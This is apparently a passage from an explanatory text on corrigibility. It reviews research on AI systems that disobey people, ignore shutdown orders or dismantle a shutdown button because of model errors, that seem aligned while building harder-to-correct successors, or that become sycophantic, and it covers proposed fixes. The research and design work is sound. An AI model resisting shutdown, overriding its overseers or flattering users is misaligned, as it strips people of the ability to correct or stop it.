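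With these stakes, the machine's reason to defer to the person disappears once it calculates that its plan is less likely to be bad than the person is to make a mistake. A machine that is 99.9% sure of its plan does better, by its own calculation, if it ignores a person who is wrong 1% of the time. Ignoring the person is appropriate if the machine's confidence is justified, but a learner with a wrong model can become just as confident, as the tea drinker's learner did.

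In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that infer a person's values from their orders and then decide whether to obey. Disobedience can be justified because people sometimes give bad orders. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. With a correct model, a robot that sometimes disobeys an imperfect person can do better than one that always obeys.

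When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how much harm a mistake in the model can do. In his example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine calculates the plan's two possible values as 2 and 54. Both are better than 1, so the machine chooses the plan whatever the person says. It values switching off at 0, so it also ignores an order to switch off. There is a 5% chance that the error is present and the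 plan is worth −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, which more than cancels the most the person could gain. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount factor can cause similar failures.

The previous theorems about deference do not cover this case, because they assume that the machine has the right probabilities for what people value. This assumption is most likely to fail when the designers have got something wrong, which is also when a shutdown button is most useful.

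### Testing the model before trusting it

Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and works out, for each one separately, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with all the right features would nearly always have obeyed, because some set of weights will make almost any single sensible order the best one. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In their simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

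Carey describes a case that this check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the person always orders the good one. The robot predicts this merged action perfectly, so it passes the check, but it then performs the bad version every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The cleaning robot that threw papers in the bin made the same mistake.

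The simulations also suggest that designers should include too many features rather than too few, although this slows learning and somewhat reduces performance. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a machine with too much uncertainty about its reward will do its job badly, and that one with the wrong kind of uncertainty may still resist shutdown. Carey adds that no practical system can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers have to use approximations, which can contain errors of their own.

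### Shutdown that doesn't depend on learned values

A system may be safer if shutdown works even when it has learned the wrong values. In Carey's example, if the machine has a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe alternative and press the shutdown button if the machine refuses. This is worth 0.9 on average, compared with a loss when the machine decides for itself.

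The rule fails if the machine can avoid situations in which the button works. Designers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward is large, it will shut itself down when nobody wants it to. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing from that point. It will then leave the button working if disabling it would reduce its reward even slightly, but it will dismantle the button if it can gain even slightly by using the parts for something else.

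Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, and a value learner that has some incentive to keep the module working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for resisting shutdown. This removes the trade-off in Carey's example. However, the system still needs a reliable way to recognise catastrophic actions, which one of the rewards is meant to prevent.

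### Optimising less

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies that limit what the system does with an incomplete goal. The first is to keep every omitted attribute at its present level. Then, if the proxy values its own attributes correctly, any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. However, nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. A robot could instead try to change as little as possible about the world, but that would also rule out many useful actions.

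The second remedy is for people to update the goal regularly. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, they all add the same utility for the resources they use, and the person should stop the robot. Utility is then 20, the highest possible.

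This works only if the robot never damages an omitted attribute without getting something in return, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the recommendation system can go from 1 to 7 in a week and its managers review it once a month, they will discover the problem after most of the damage is done. If we can't assume the robot avoids needless damage, the only way to guarantee that the person loses nothing is to switch it off immediately. The two remedies also work together. If the robot keeps omitted attributes fixed and people keep choosing suitable ones for it to trade off, utility converges to its maximum.

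Speed is a particular concern if AI systems help build their successors. Wentworth suggests that a system that tries to look as if it is doing what people want could design a more convincing successor. Each generation would then be harder to correct than the last.

### Doing without an inferred reward

Designers could also avoid building systems that optimise an inferred reward function. A machine can instead copy experts' actions directly or follow instructions one task at a time. Such a machine is less likely to seek out the strange situations in which a mistaken reward function does the most damage, though it may also lack some of the benefits of outperforming people.

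Replacing human ratings with written rules is a less drastic change, but the rules can also leave things out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked qualities that were likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had an automated judge score answers for them. They then trained a small language model on the scores. This raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with training that played down the same qualities.

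Imitation has the same weakness if the examples are poor. In Yang and colleagues' study, the models were already about as sycophantic, on average, after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model, as the finished versions were.
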